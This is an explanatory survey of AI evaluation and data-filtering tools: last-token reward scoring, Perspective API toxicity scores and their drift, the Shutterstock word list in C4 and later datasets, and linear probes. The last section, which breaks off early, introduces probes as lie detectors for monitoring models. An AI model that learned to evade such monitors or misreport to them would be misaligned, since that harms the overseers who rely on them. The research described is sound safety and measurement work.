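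The team trained the 70-billion-parameter models only with settings that had worked well at the smaller size and did not repeat the full comparison. No one appears to have published a test of the one-epoch rule on the reward models behind the largest current systems.

### Reading the score at the last token

In the language models that developers turn into reward models, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire response. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, also used the final token's vector for text classification, passing it to a small new output layer. The practice in reward models probably comes from there, judging by the similar design.

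The last token's vector can draw on the whole response but may not summarise it well, because pretraining shapes that vector to predict the next token. One alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the tokens.

*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) compared ways of computing the reward score, using LLaMA-7B and comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Reading the score at the last token of the text gave the highest accuracy throughout training, ahead of mean pooling, max pooling and reading it at an added end-of-text token. The researchers suspected that the end-of-text token did badly because LLaMA had not seen it in pretraining and could not learn it from fewer than 200,000 comparisons. The summarisation reward models read their scores at such a token, so "last token" can mean either the last token of the text or an added end-of-text token, and the two can give different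 results.

The test limited inputs to 512 tokens. Accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness data was lowest when the code cut off the end of longer texts and highest when it cut off the beginning. This makes sense if the score depends on a vector at the end of the response.

Researchers were still comparing last-token scoring with alternatives in 2026. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that scores several responses at once and reads each score at that response's last token. The paper compares this method with mean pooling and with combinations of the first and last tokens. *AdaJudge* (2026) argues that any single method loses information, because the final token matters most for reasoning while evidence of style is spread across the response. Its reward model combines the last token, the mean and a learned weighting of all tokens, in proportions that depend on the prompt.

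Work on a related task favours mean pooling more clearly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a method for finding the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. On one set of failures, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the basic version of the method found the right step 39% of the time with mean pooling and 29% with the last token. The researchers concluded that the last token's vector mostly reflects what comes next. A reward model could overcome this more easily, because its training pushes the network to gather useful information at the last token.

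Direct evidence supports last-token scoring for short responses from a 2023 model. There appears to be no published comparison for reward models that score reasoning many thousands of tokens long, where the score is read at a final token that is much further from most of the text.

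## Toxicity scores made for comment sections

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text's toxicity, meaning how rude or hostile it is, from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help publishers moderate reader comments. Within a few years it had become the standard measure of toxicity in language models, and some developers also used it to choose the text they trained their models on.

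### A tool for moderators

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Jigsaw's comment-scoring tool to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted in Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in video game circles. Jigsaw concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and that websites could not read every comment. Moderators could use the tool to sort comments by score, warn people before they posted, or publish low-scoring comments without review. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because the models would always make some mistakes.

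The definition of toxicity reflects this purpose. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of a discussion. To get training labels, Jigsaw had at least ten crowdworkers rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Some of the comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a severe one that many readers miss.

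### RealToxicityPrompts and HELM

Perspective came into AI safety research mainly through a benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which measures how readily language models produce toxic text. There was far too much text for people to label, so Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to select 100,000 sentences from a collection of web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They cut each sentence in half. The model being tested receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which Perspective then scores.

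The benchmark reports two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For prompts that Perspective rated non-toxic, the five models in the original study had toxicity probabilities between 44% and 60%.

Taking the worst of 25 continuations also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 2% of its continuations at random. The chance of at least one false alarm per prompt is 1 − 0.98²⁵, so the model would get a toxicity probability of about 40%. With five continuations per prompt, it would get about 10%.

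Gehman and colleagues checked how well Perspective worked on machine-written text. Their own judgments agreed with its labels on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgments and its scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. The samples were small, but the results suggested that Perspective was less accurate on machine-written text.

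HELM, a broad benchmark that Stanford University launched in November 2022, included RealToxicityPrompts among its tests but changed the procedure. It used 1,000 prompts with five continuations for each. It also used Perspective's score for the first section of text that Perspective picked out, whereas the original used the score for the whole text. HELM toxicity results are therefore not comparable with those from papers that followed the original procedure.

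In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used Perspective to test models or reduce harmful training data. She recalled that Jigsaw had designed the tool with "people talking to each other" in mind.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, searched for research that used or studied the tool and found 241 papers.

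| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Critiques of the tool itself | 18 |

Ninety of these papers applied it to language models, either to evaluate them or to filter their training text. The split is approximate because one person assigned the categories, and a language model used to check them gave the same category only 80% of the time.

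Hartmann and colleagues give practical reasons for Perspective API's popularity. It was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and came from a well-known company. Each study that used it also gave researchers another set of results to compare with, which was a further reason to use it.

### Missing context, looser labels and a length limit

Perspective scores each text in isolation. A human moderator can check a score against the rest of the thread, but an automated benchmark has no such check. RealToxicityPrompts scores the continuation without its prompt, so "Yes, I completely agree" gets a low score even if the prompt was an attack on an ethnic group. Stopping after 20 tokens causes the opposite error, scores that are too high. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) points out that the cutoff can split a word and leave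 a fragment such as "ass", which can trigger the classifier.

Scoring comments without their context was a reasonable choice. In a study summarised on Jigsaw's *Research* page, seeing the previous comment changed some human judgments of toxicity, but giving classifiers the same context did not make them more accurate.

The training labels also follow a broader definition than the published one, which requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave. Rieder and Skop quote the instructions to crowdworkers, which add "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing their views. Under those instructions, a comment can count as toxic just for being rude, or for putting people off even if it is polite. Welbl and colleagues describe the score using the published definition, while *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper on a large language model, describes it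 using a version with "or".

Even for comments, the link between toxicity and people leaving a discussion is uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media, so such posts apparently keep some readers engaged. The link is even harder to apply to a chatbot, whose user is usually not in a discussion with other people.

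Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 80 to 90 English words), a limit missing from its published documentation. The limit doesn't affect a 20-token continuation and has little effect on a typical comment, but many chatbot answers and most web pages are longer. An answer that began politely and became abusive in its third paragraph could get a low toxicity score.

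### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw regularly retrained its models, which is sensible for moderation because slang and insults change. It did not announce every update, and users could not stay on an older version. When researchers compared new results with published scores, the two might therefore have come from different models.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by using the service to rescore the 2020 RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, although the counts in its table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The dataset's makers had selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, but only 5,228 were still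 in the top quarter after rescoring.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the beginning of a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for several prompts with misspelled or compound swear words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5. A moderator would want the newer model, but a benchmark needs to use the same model throughout, even if that model makes more mistakes.

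Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. The share of outputs counted as toxic, HELM's main toxicity measure, changed for 13 models. This produced 24 changes in rank, because a model's rank can change when other models' values do. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The large jump partly reflects how close together the models' values were. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

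Rescoring only part of the data causes another error. Benchmarks report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. HELM kept the prompt labels from 2020 but scored new outputs with the current service, which by then rated many of the "toxic" prompts as non-toxic. This made models look safer on toxic prompts than they would have with up-to-date labels.

The problem also affected research on reducing toxicity. One method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when it was published. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later and got 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had taken its results for earlier methods from a 2021 study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA compared less well with most of the earlier ones.

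### What a score of 0.9 means

Gehman and colleagues wrote that they could interpret the score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated it. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are toxic. But this holds only for collections like the one used for calibration. Jigsaw used a collection with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, according to Hartmann and colleagues, while real collections contain far fewer toxic texts.

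The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence. At an even split, the odds before reading a text are 1 to 1. A score of 0.9 means that the odds afterwards are 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 to 1, so the text itself multiplied the odds by 9. If only 2% of texts are toxic, the odds start at 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. Then

0.0204 × 9 ≈ 0.184

and converting the odds back to a probability gives

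0.184 ÷ 1.184 ≈ 16%

So about five in six texts with that score would be harmless. The table repeats the calculation for other scores and base rates (the share of toxic texts in the collection).

| Score | Probability at a 50% base rate | At 10% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 31% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |

A text that scores 0.5, the benchmark's cutoff, is only as likely to be toxic as a text picked at random.

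The calculation assumes that the new toxic and harmless texts each resemble their counterparts in the calibration set, and that only the proportions differ. This assumption is doubtful when the calibration set contains comments and the new texts come from a language model. The calculation therefore shows the size of the base-rate effect, but finding the actual probability requires human labels for the new texts.

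In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) collected such labels for tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. Five annotators judged 1,000 tweets spread evenly across Perspective's score range. For a tweet that scored about 0.7, the probability that a majority would call it toxic was only about 20%. Part of the gap may come from disagreement among the annotators, one of whom marked 12 tweets as toxic while another marked 103. Recalibrating the scores on 80% of the labelled tweets reduced the average squared error on the rest from 0.25 to 0.06, so a fairly small set of labels can correct much of the error.

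### Cutoffs for publishing, testing and filtering

According to Vidgen and colleagues, Jigsaw recommended a cutoff of 0.8 for moderation. They thought Jigsaw calibrated its scores mainly to keep that cutoff useful as its models changed. Language model researchers mostly used other cutoffs.

| Use | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw's recommendation for moderation | 0.8 |
| Coral's comment software, rejecting a comment | 0.8 |
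| RealToxicityPrompts, counting a text as toxic | 0.5 |
| OpenDCAI's filter, removing training text | 0.5 |
| Welbl and colleagues, removing training text | 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 |

The second and fourth rows are software defaults. The Coral Project documents one for its moderation plugin, and OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025) documents the other for a tool that prepares training data. Hartmann and colleagues found that other studies also used cutoffs such as 0.7, often without reporting them.

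A different cutoff can be justified when errors have different consequences. Rejecting a harmless comment silences someone, so a publisher has reason to set a high cutoff. A developer with plenty of training text may accept losing harmless pages to remove a few toxic ones. But the choice can change a result considerably. In the election data, ten tweets sent to one candidate counted as toxic at a cutoff of 0.7, and two at 0.8.

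### What detoxification cost

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested what happens when developers use the score to make a model less toxic. They trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages that its makers had already filtered with a word list. They trained one model on all of C4 and the others on versions without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. By the calculation above, a document that scores 0.05 has about a 0.1% chance of being toxic if the base rate is 2%, so the strictest filter must have removed a lot of harmless text.

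The filters reduced toxicity as measured by the benchmark. For non-toxic prompts, the strictest filter lowered toxicity probability from 44% to 17%. Adding a second classifier to screen the model's outputs lowered it to 1%.

The researchers then had at least three people rate each continuation. Average human ratings of toxicity also fell, in nearly the same order as the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, the remaining high scores were poor evidence of toxicity, since raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The base-rate effect would produce this pattern, because false alarms make up more of the high scores as real toxicity becomes rarer. The word "gay" was an obvious trigger for some false alarms, and it appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 under the strictest filter.

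Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With the strictest filter, it performed about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. Part of this loss may come from having less text to learn from, although the researchers saw no sign that the models had overfitted the smaller datasets.

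Filtering affected the model's predictions unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for the sentences about women. Predictions for text about Hispanic Americans worsened the most of any ethnic group tested. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, a dialect that toxicity classifiers flag too often, than for tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English.

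The automatic score also suggested a difference in toxicity between dialects that human raters did not see. When the strictly filtered model continued tweets in African-American English, its toxicity probability was 22%, compared with 14% for tweets in the other dialect. Human raters gave the two sets average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

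In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of harm with other methods. They applied four detoxification techniques to a medium-sized GPT-2, using comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One technique, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

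The gap widened as detoxification got stronger, for every technique that Xu and colleagues tested at different strengths. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. With another technique, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting tested, which is extreme.

They also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect, with the original GPT-2's. The detoxified models wrote text that was less toxic but generally less fluent and less relevant, and the decline was greater for African-American English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect tend to misjudge it as toxic, and abusive comments often name the group they attack, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the groups' names with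 toxicity. Xu and colleagues did not use Perspective to steer these models, so the result is evidence about Jigsaw's labels more than about the service.

### One tool as filter, labeller and grader

Welbl and colleagues say they chose Perspective as their filter because it was the closest match to the automatic evaluation. That is a good way to improve a benchmark score, but it means the same classifier filters the training text and scores the result. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar circularity in which researchers label training data with Perspective's scores, train a model on those labels, and then report Perspective's scores as the model's results.

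A made-up example shows why this hides mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 20 are toxic. The classifier catches ten of them, misses the other ten because they contain no obvious insults, and wrongly flags 30 harmless sentences about gay people, so it reports a toxicity rate of 4%. The developer then uses the classifier to filter the training data, removing everything it flags. The new model stops writing toxic sentences like the ten the classifier caught, and also harmless ones like the 30 it wrongly flagged.

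The reported toxicity rate falls from 4% to zero, but the real rate only halves, from 2% to 1%, because the filter and the test both miss the subtle insults. The model has also lost the ability to write the 30 harmless sentences, and losing them improves its test score.

Human ratings avoid this circularity, and Welbl and colleagues used them to discover the false alarms. A second classifier helps less if it learned from similar labels. Welbl and colleagues screened outputs with a separate model so that Perspective would not be both filter and grader, but they trained that model on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw had published. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing circle is qualitative, so nobody has yet measured how much this circularity distorted results across the field.

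### What Jigsaw and the tool did well

Much of the evidence against Perspective comes from Jigsaw itself. Its researchers reported in 2018 that an early model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They built tests that put identity terms into otherwise identical sentences, and tried to correct the bias by adding Wikipedia text that used those terms harmlessly. They added 4,620 examples to the original 127,820, according to slides hosted by Data Council. Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce the bias further. The correction was limited because the team had chosen the identity terms by hand, and later studies still found that the tool overrated the toxicity of African-American English and of text about LGBT people.

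Jigsaw's Vasserman also warned developers about filtering, telling Tech Brew that it was "easy to overdo it" and that a model trained on overfiltered text might be unable to discuss some identities. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's openness makes it look worse than its closed competitors, whose faults are harder to document.

Perspective was also better than many alternatives. Vidgen and colleagues measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, on the British election tweets. Perspective scored 0.90 and a widely used academic hate-speech classifier scored 0.75, though the two were tested on separate samples with different definitions of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a representative day on Twitter in which Perspective again beat academic models, although it performed poorly at detecting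 hate speech. In 2020, a researcher who rejected Perspective would probably have had to use a less accurate classifier or run a much smaller study.

### The shutdown and the successors

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score by running the text again.

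Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and archived the 5,897,618 resulting scores. Because Perspective does not disclose its model version, they recorded the time of each request. They published the scores with record identifiers but without the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive provides a fixed standard for testing new classifiers on old texts. It doesn't cover the output of new language models, so researchers can't get Perspective results for future models on RealToxicityPrompts or HELM.

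Some replacements keep the old definition of toxicity. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, does so because its developers trained it on the data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. According to its documentation, it tends to rate swearing as toxic whatever the writer's intention. But anyone can download Detoxify and keep using the same copy, which avoids silent retraining.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service, sorts text into 13 categories of its own, so it does not inherit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. But its usual model name always points to the latest version, so scores can change without any change in the user's code, as Perspective's did.

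Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy. The user can supply the policy, so the definition of toxicity can vary between studies. A team that pasted in Jigsaw's wording would carry the old default into the new tool. In *Toxicity Scorer*, a technical report from the software company Weights & Biases, a small version of Llama Guard was the best open model on OpenAI's moderation data but did badly on data from Jigsaw's competition. Different definitions could explain this, but the model also missed some obviously toxic comments, so it may be weak on that kind of text.

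## A stock-photo site's word list as a training-data filter

Before Welbl and colleagues filtered the web pages in C4 by toxicity score, Google's researchers had already removed every page that contained any word on a list from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. Shutterstock's staff had made the list to keep certain words out of search suggestions.

### From search suggestions to C4

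Shutterstock used *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to filter its recommendation engine and search autocomplete. The staff chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They acknowledged that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and that the list was their best guess.

Shutterstock published the list under an open licence, invited additions and packaged it so that programmers could install it with one command. It grew to cover 27 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a study of language models' vocabularies, used a version with 403 words.

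Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 to train T5, a model for tasks such as translation, summarisation and answering questions. They started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that most of the text was not natural language. They used simple rules to remove pages that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or any word on Shutterstock's list. They explained that offensive language, like code and placeholder text, was unlikely to help with their tasks. They therefore used the list to remove unhelpful text, not as a safety measure. In their description, they don't say why they chose this list or why one listed word was enough to remove a page.

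### What a single word costs a long page

Hiding a search suggestion barely inconveniences users, because they can still type the word. A company can therefore include words on its list that are usually harmless. C4's rule deletes the whole page when it finds a listed word, so a model can't learn from anything on that page. The list includes "sex", for example, so the rule removes a page about sex discrimination law along with the pornography.

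The rule also removes long pages more often than short ones. Suppose a listed word appears on average once in 10,000 words of ordinary text, independently of the words around it. The chance that a page of *n* words contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If listed words occur at the same rate in both, a 500-word page passes the filter about 95% of the time and a 20,000-word page about 14%. On real pages, offensive words tend to cluster, but longer pages are still more likely to be removed.

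The dataset's sizes with and without the word list fit this pattern. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens before the word filter, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens after it. The filter therefore removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. Some of this gap could have another cause, such as sexual stories being longer than typical web pages.

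The filter also affected how T5 splits text into tokens. Raffel and colleagues derived the model's English vocabulary from the filtered pages, so it had no entry for the listed words, and T5 splits "sex" into two pieces, "s" and "ex".

### The pages C4 left out

Raffel and colleagues had released scripts for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues published ready-made copies, including one with every filter except the word list. Comparing that copy with the standard C4 showed which pages the list had removed.

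They automatically sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters based on the words in each page. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

Dodge and colleagues then used an existing model, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, to assign each page to its most likely English dialect.

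| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The removal rates differ greatly, but the word list was not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. The table's figures imply that such pages made up only about 0.11% of the dataset before the list removed any. The dialect assignments are also approximate, since a model trained on tweets may misjudge longer and more formal text.

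Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns that mention identity, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "women", and calculated how much more often each one appeared in removed pages than chance would predict. They did not report removal rates for these mentions. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. In a manual check of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore text the filter was meant to remove, but the exceptions included pages about same-sex marriage.

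Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web data. They expected models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train models with and without the filter to measure the effect.

A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four filters, including Shutterstock's list, over sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and kept those that at least one filter flagged. Among these sentences, Shutterstock's list matched 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. A list of racial and misogynist slurs matched only 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, because it lacked vocabulary related to transgender people. The choice of list can therefore reverse which group loses more text. These percentages cover only sentences that some filter flagged,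 so they are not removal rates for all text about these groups.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. This figure covers all four filters together, and the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share could be quite different in ordinary text.

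### The list in later datasets

RedPajama-V2, an open collection of web text, made the list easier to reuse. *RedPajama* (2024) describes the quality signals that come with each page, which are measurements such as its word count. One signal is the number of words on the page that appear in Shutterstock's list, so a developer can apply the list by choosing a cutoff, without opening the list itself.

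Some developers kept C4's cutoff. *Suri* (2024), which presents a dataset for training models to write long texts, allowed no listed words in pages of 2,048 to 5,024 words. At the rate in the earlier example, about 20% to 40% of harmless pages that long would fail. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) also applied C4's rule through RedPajama's signals, describing it as the removal of documents "containing toxic words". Shutterstock had used the list to avoid awkward suggestions, and Raffel and colleagues had used it to get text that would help with their tasks, but these later developers treated it as a test for toxicity.

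*Fietje* (2024), which introduces a Dutch language model, applied the same rule with its own list of Dutch words, removing every document that contained any of them. The list included "idioot" (idiot) and "zak", which can be an insult but also means a bag. The paper acknowledges the ambiguity and says that future versions will refine the list and add other measures.

Other developers raised the cutoff. For *LiLiuM* (2024), eBay kept pages with fewer than five listed words. In the earlier example, this would raise a 20,000-word page's chance of being kept from 14% to about 95%, but a 100,000-word book would still have only about a 3% chance. A cutoff based on the share of listed words would avoid this bias against long texts. According to *WebCode2M* (2024), which describes a dataset of web page designs, ordinary pages may contain a few bad words, while adult sites contain many more. Its developers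 therefore removed only pages with more than 20, a number they chose by experimenting on the first portion of their data. Meta used a similar count more narrowly, to help find adult websites that were missing from lists of blocked domains, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes the web dataset behind the Falcon models, contains the clearest rejection of word matching. Citing the audit by Dodge and colleagues, it argues that matching words in page text removes too much legal and medical material. It also rejects classifiers that analyze the text, citing evidence from Welbl and colleagues that these remove too much content from minorities. RefinedWeb's adult-content filter therefore checks only web addresses.

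By late 2026, a count of blocked terms could be one of many signals that developers computed for each web page, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). The report does not name the word list, so a link to Shutterstock's is only a guess. It also includes signals similar to C4's rules on curly brackets and placeholder text, but these measure proportions instead of triggering automatic removal.

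Reflection's developers chose their filters by testing candidate rules on a sample of pages that a language model had scored for quality. They calculated how much each rule raised the average score relative to the share of text it removed, and read examples of what it would remove and keep before adopting it. Their tests of the quality classifier included well-written documents on taboo subjects, which a word list would often reject.

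They had good reason to distrust standard cutoffs. They tested a common set of filters from an earlier dataset, MassiveWeb, on their final mathematics, code and science pages, and found that the filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each category. These filters are separate from the word list, but the result shows how much useful text a familiar cutoff can remove from a specialised collection.

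### The Toulouse blocklists

RefinedWeb's filter also came from another field. The University of Toulouse in France hosts UT1, a collection of website blocklists sorted by subject. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that schools usually use these lists to control internet access, and that Fabrice Prigent updates them two or three times a week with contributions from people and automated searches. The adult list had about 3.7 million entries.

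A blocklist made for a school can be too strict for filtering training data. A school may reasonably block a whole blogging platform because it hosts some adult pages, since pupils can read the other blogs at home. A developer who blocks the same platform removes all of its blogs from the training data.

RefinedWeb checked for this problem before using the lists. It selected categories such as adult sites, phishing, gambling and file hosting, which together covered about 4.6 million domains, and tested them on 832 million pages. The lists matched 6.04 million pages, or 0.73%. RefinedWeb then inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches and found fewer than 100 harmless sites, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. It took these off the list because they had so many pages that they made up a significant part of the removed text.

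RefinedWeb also used its own word lists to check web addresses. A few unmistakable terms blocked an address even inside a longer word, while others had to appear as whole words. Milder terms such as "sex" and "webcam" blocked an address only if at least two appeared. The list of fragments left out "ass" because it would match "Massachusetts". RefinedWeb borrowed the Toulouse lists deliberately, since its developers tested them on their own data and corrected them.

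Later projects used the Toulouse lists in different ways. *GlotCC* (2024), a paper on a collection of web text in minority languages, labels pages with the Toulouse categories without removing any, mainly because the lists wrongly include some sites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks sites on the lists, and others based on how many of their pages contain certain expressions. Its developers accepted that this would remove many harmless sites in order to reduce harmful behaviour in trained models. Suri, LiLiuM and Lucie applied the lists through RedPajama's signals, which include them but not RefinedWeb's corrections.

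*Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a use much closer to the original. Its model answers a search query with the address of a web page, so blocking an address keeps users from being sent there. Its developers removed 2.6% of the addresses from the larger model's released table, mostly because of the Toulouse adult list. They calculated that the removal would lower the share of queries with a correct first result from 59.6% to 58.7%.

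### When a crude list is a good choice

Filtering billions of pages with a word list takes little compute, and anyone can read the list and see exactly why it removed a page. Dodge and colleagues could identify every page it had removed because the list was public and the rule was simple. Researchers can also save a copy of the list and get the same results years later, which they could never do with Perspective.

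Simple lists can also find text that other methods miss. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) examined a common filter that rejects pages whose language differs too much from a high-quality source such as Wikipedia. The filter caught many sexual sites but missed much of the hate speech that word counts and statistical methods found. In the 2026 audit, Shutterstock's list agreed with three modern guard models more than the other filters did. However, the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content the guard models flagged, so this agreement is weak evidence that the list filtered correctly.

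Developers can also write a crude word list for a stated safety purpose and test how well it serves that purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how text about AI affects the models trained on it. Its researchers wanted to remove stories and discussions in which intelligent machines or other non-human beings come into conflict with people. They wrote a list with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", then labelled 529 documents, 230 of which contained such material. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. C4's word list would have met that limit if measured in pages, but it removed more than 20% of tokens.

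The resulting list still caught many documents about science, software, ecology and government. The researchers also set their target using the same labelled documents they used to evaluate the list, so catching all of them would not guarantee that the list would do as well on new text. But other researchers can check the stated target and limit, as they can the narrower aim of the "Deep Ignorance" study, which filtered out text about biological threats.

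## Linear probes from network analysis to lie detection

A linear probe classifies the activations that a model computes while it reads or writes, whereas word lists and toxicity classifiers work on text. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent, and safety researchers later used them to detect lies. They kept much of the method, including the training examples and the main reported score, although a detector that monitors millions of responses has to meet requirements that a laboratory analysis does not.

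### What a probe measures

Each layer of a network turns its input into a vector, h, which is often several thousand numbers long. To detect a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the function that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a score difference into a probability. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the others.

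Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to successive layers of image-recognition networks. In one network, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw image misidentified the object 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The error fell because later layers contain information about the image in a form that a linear classifier can use, which is what a probe measures. They can't contain more information about the image than earlier layers, because the network computes them from those layers.

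The same paper contains early evidence that a good probe result doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, its random layers still reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs could overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

### Parts of speech and the control task

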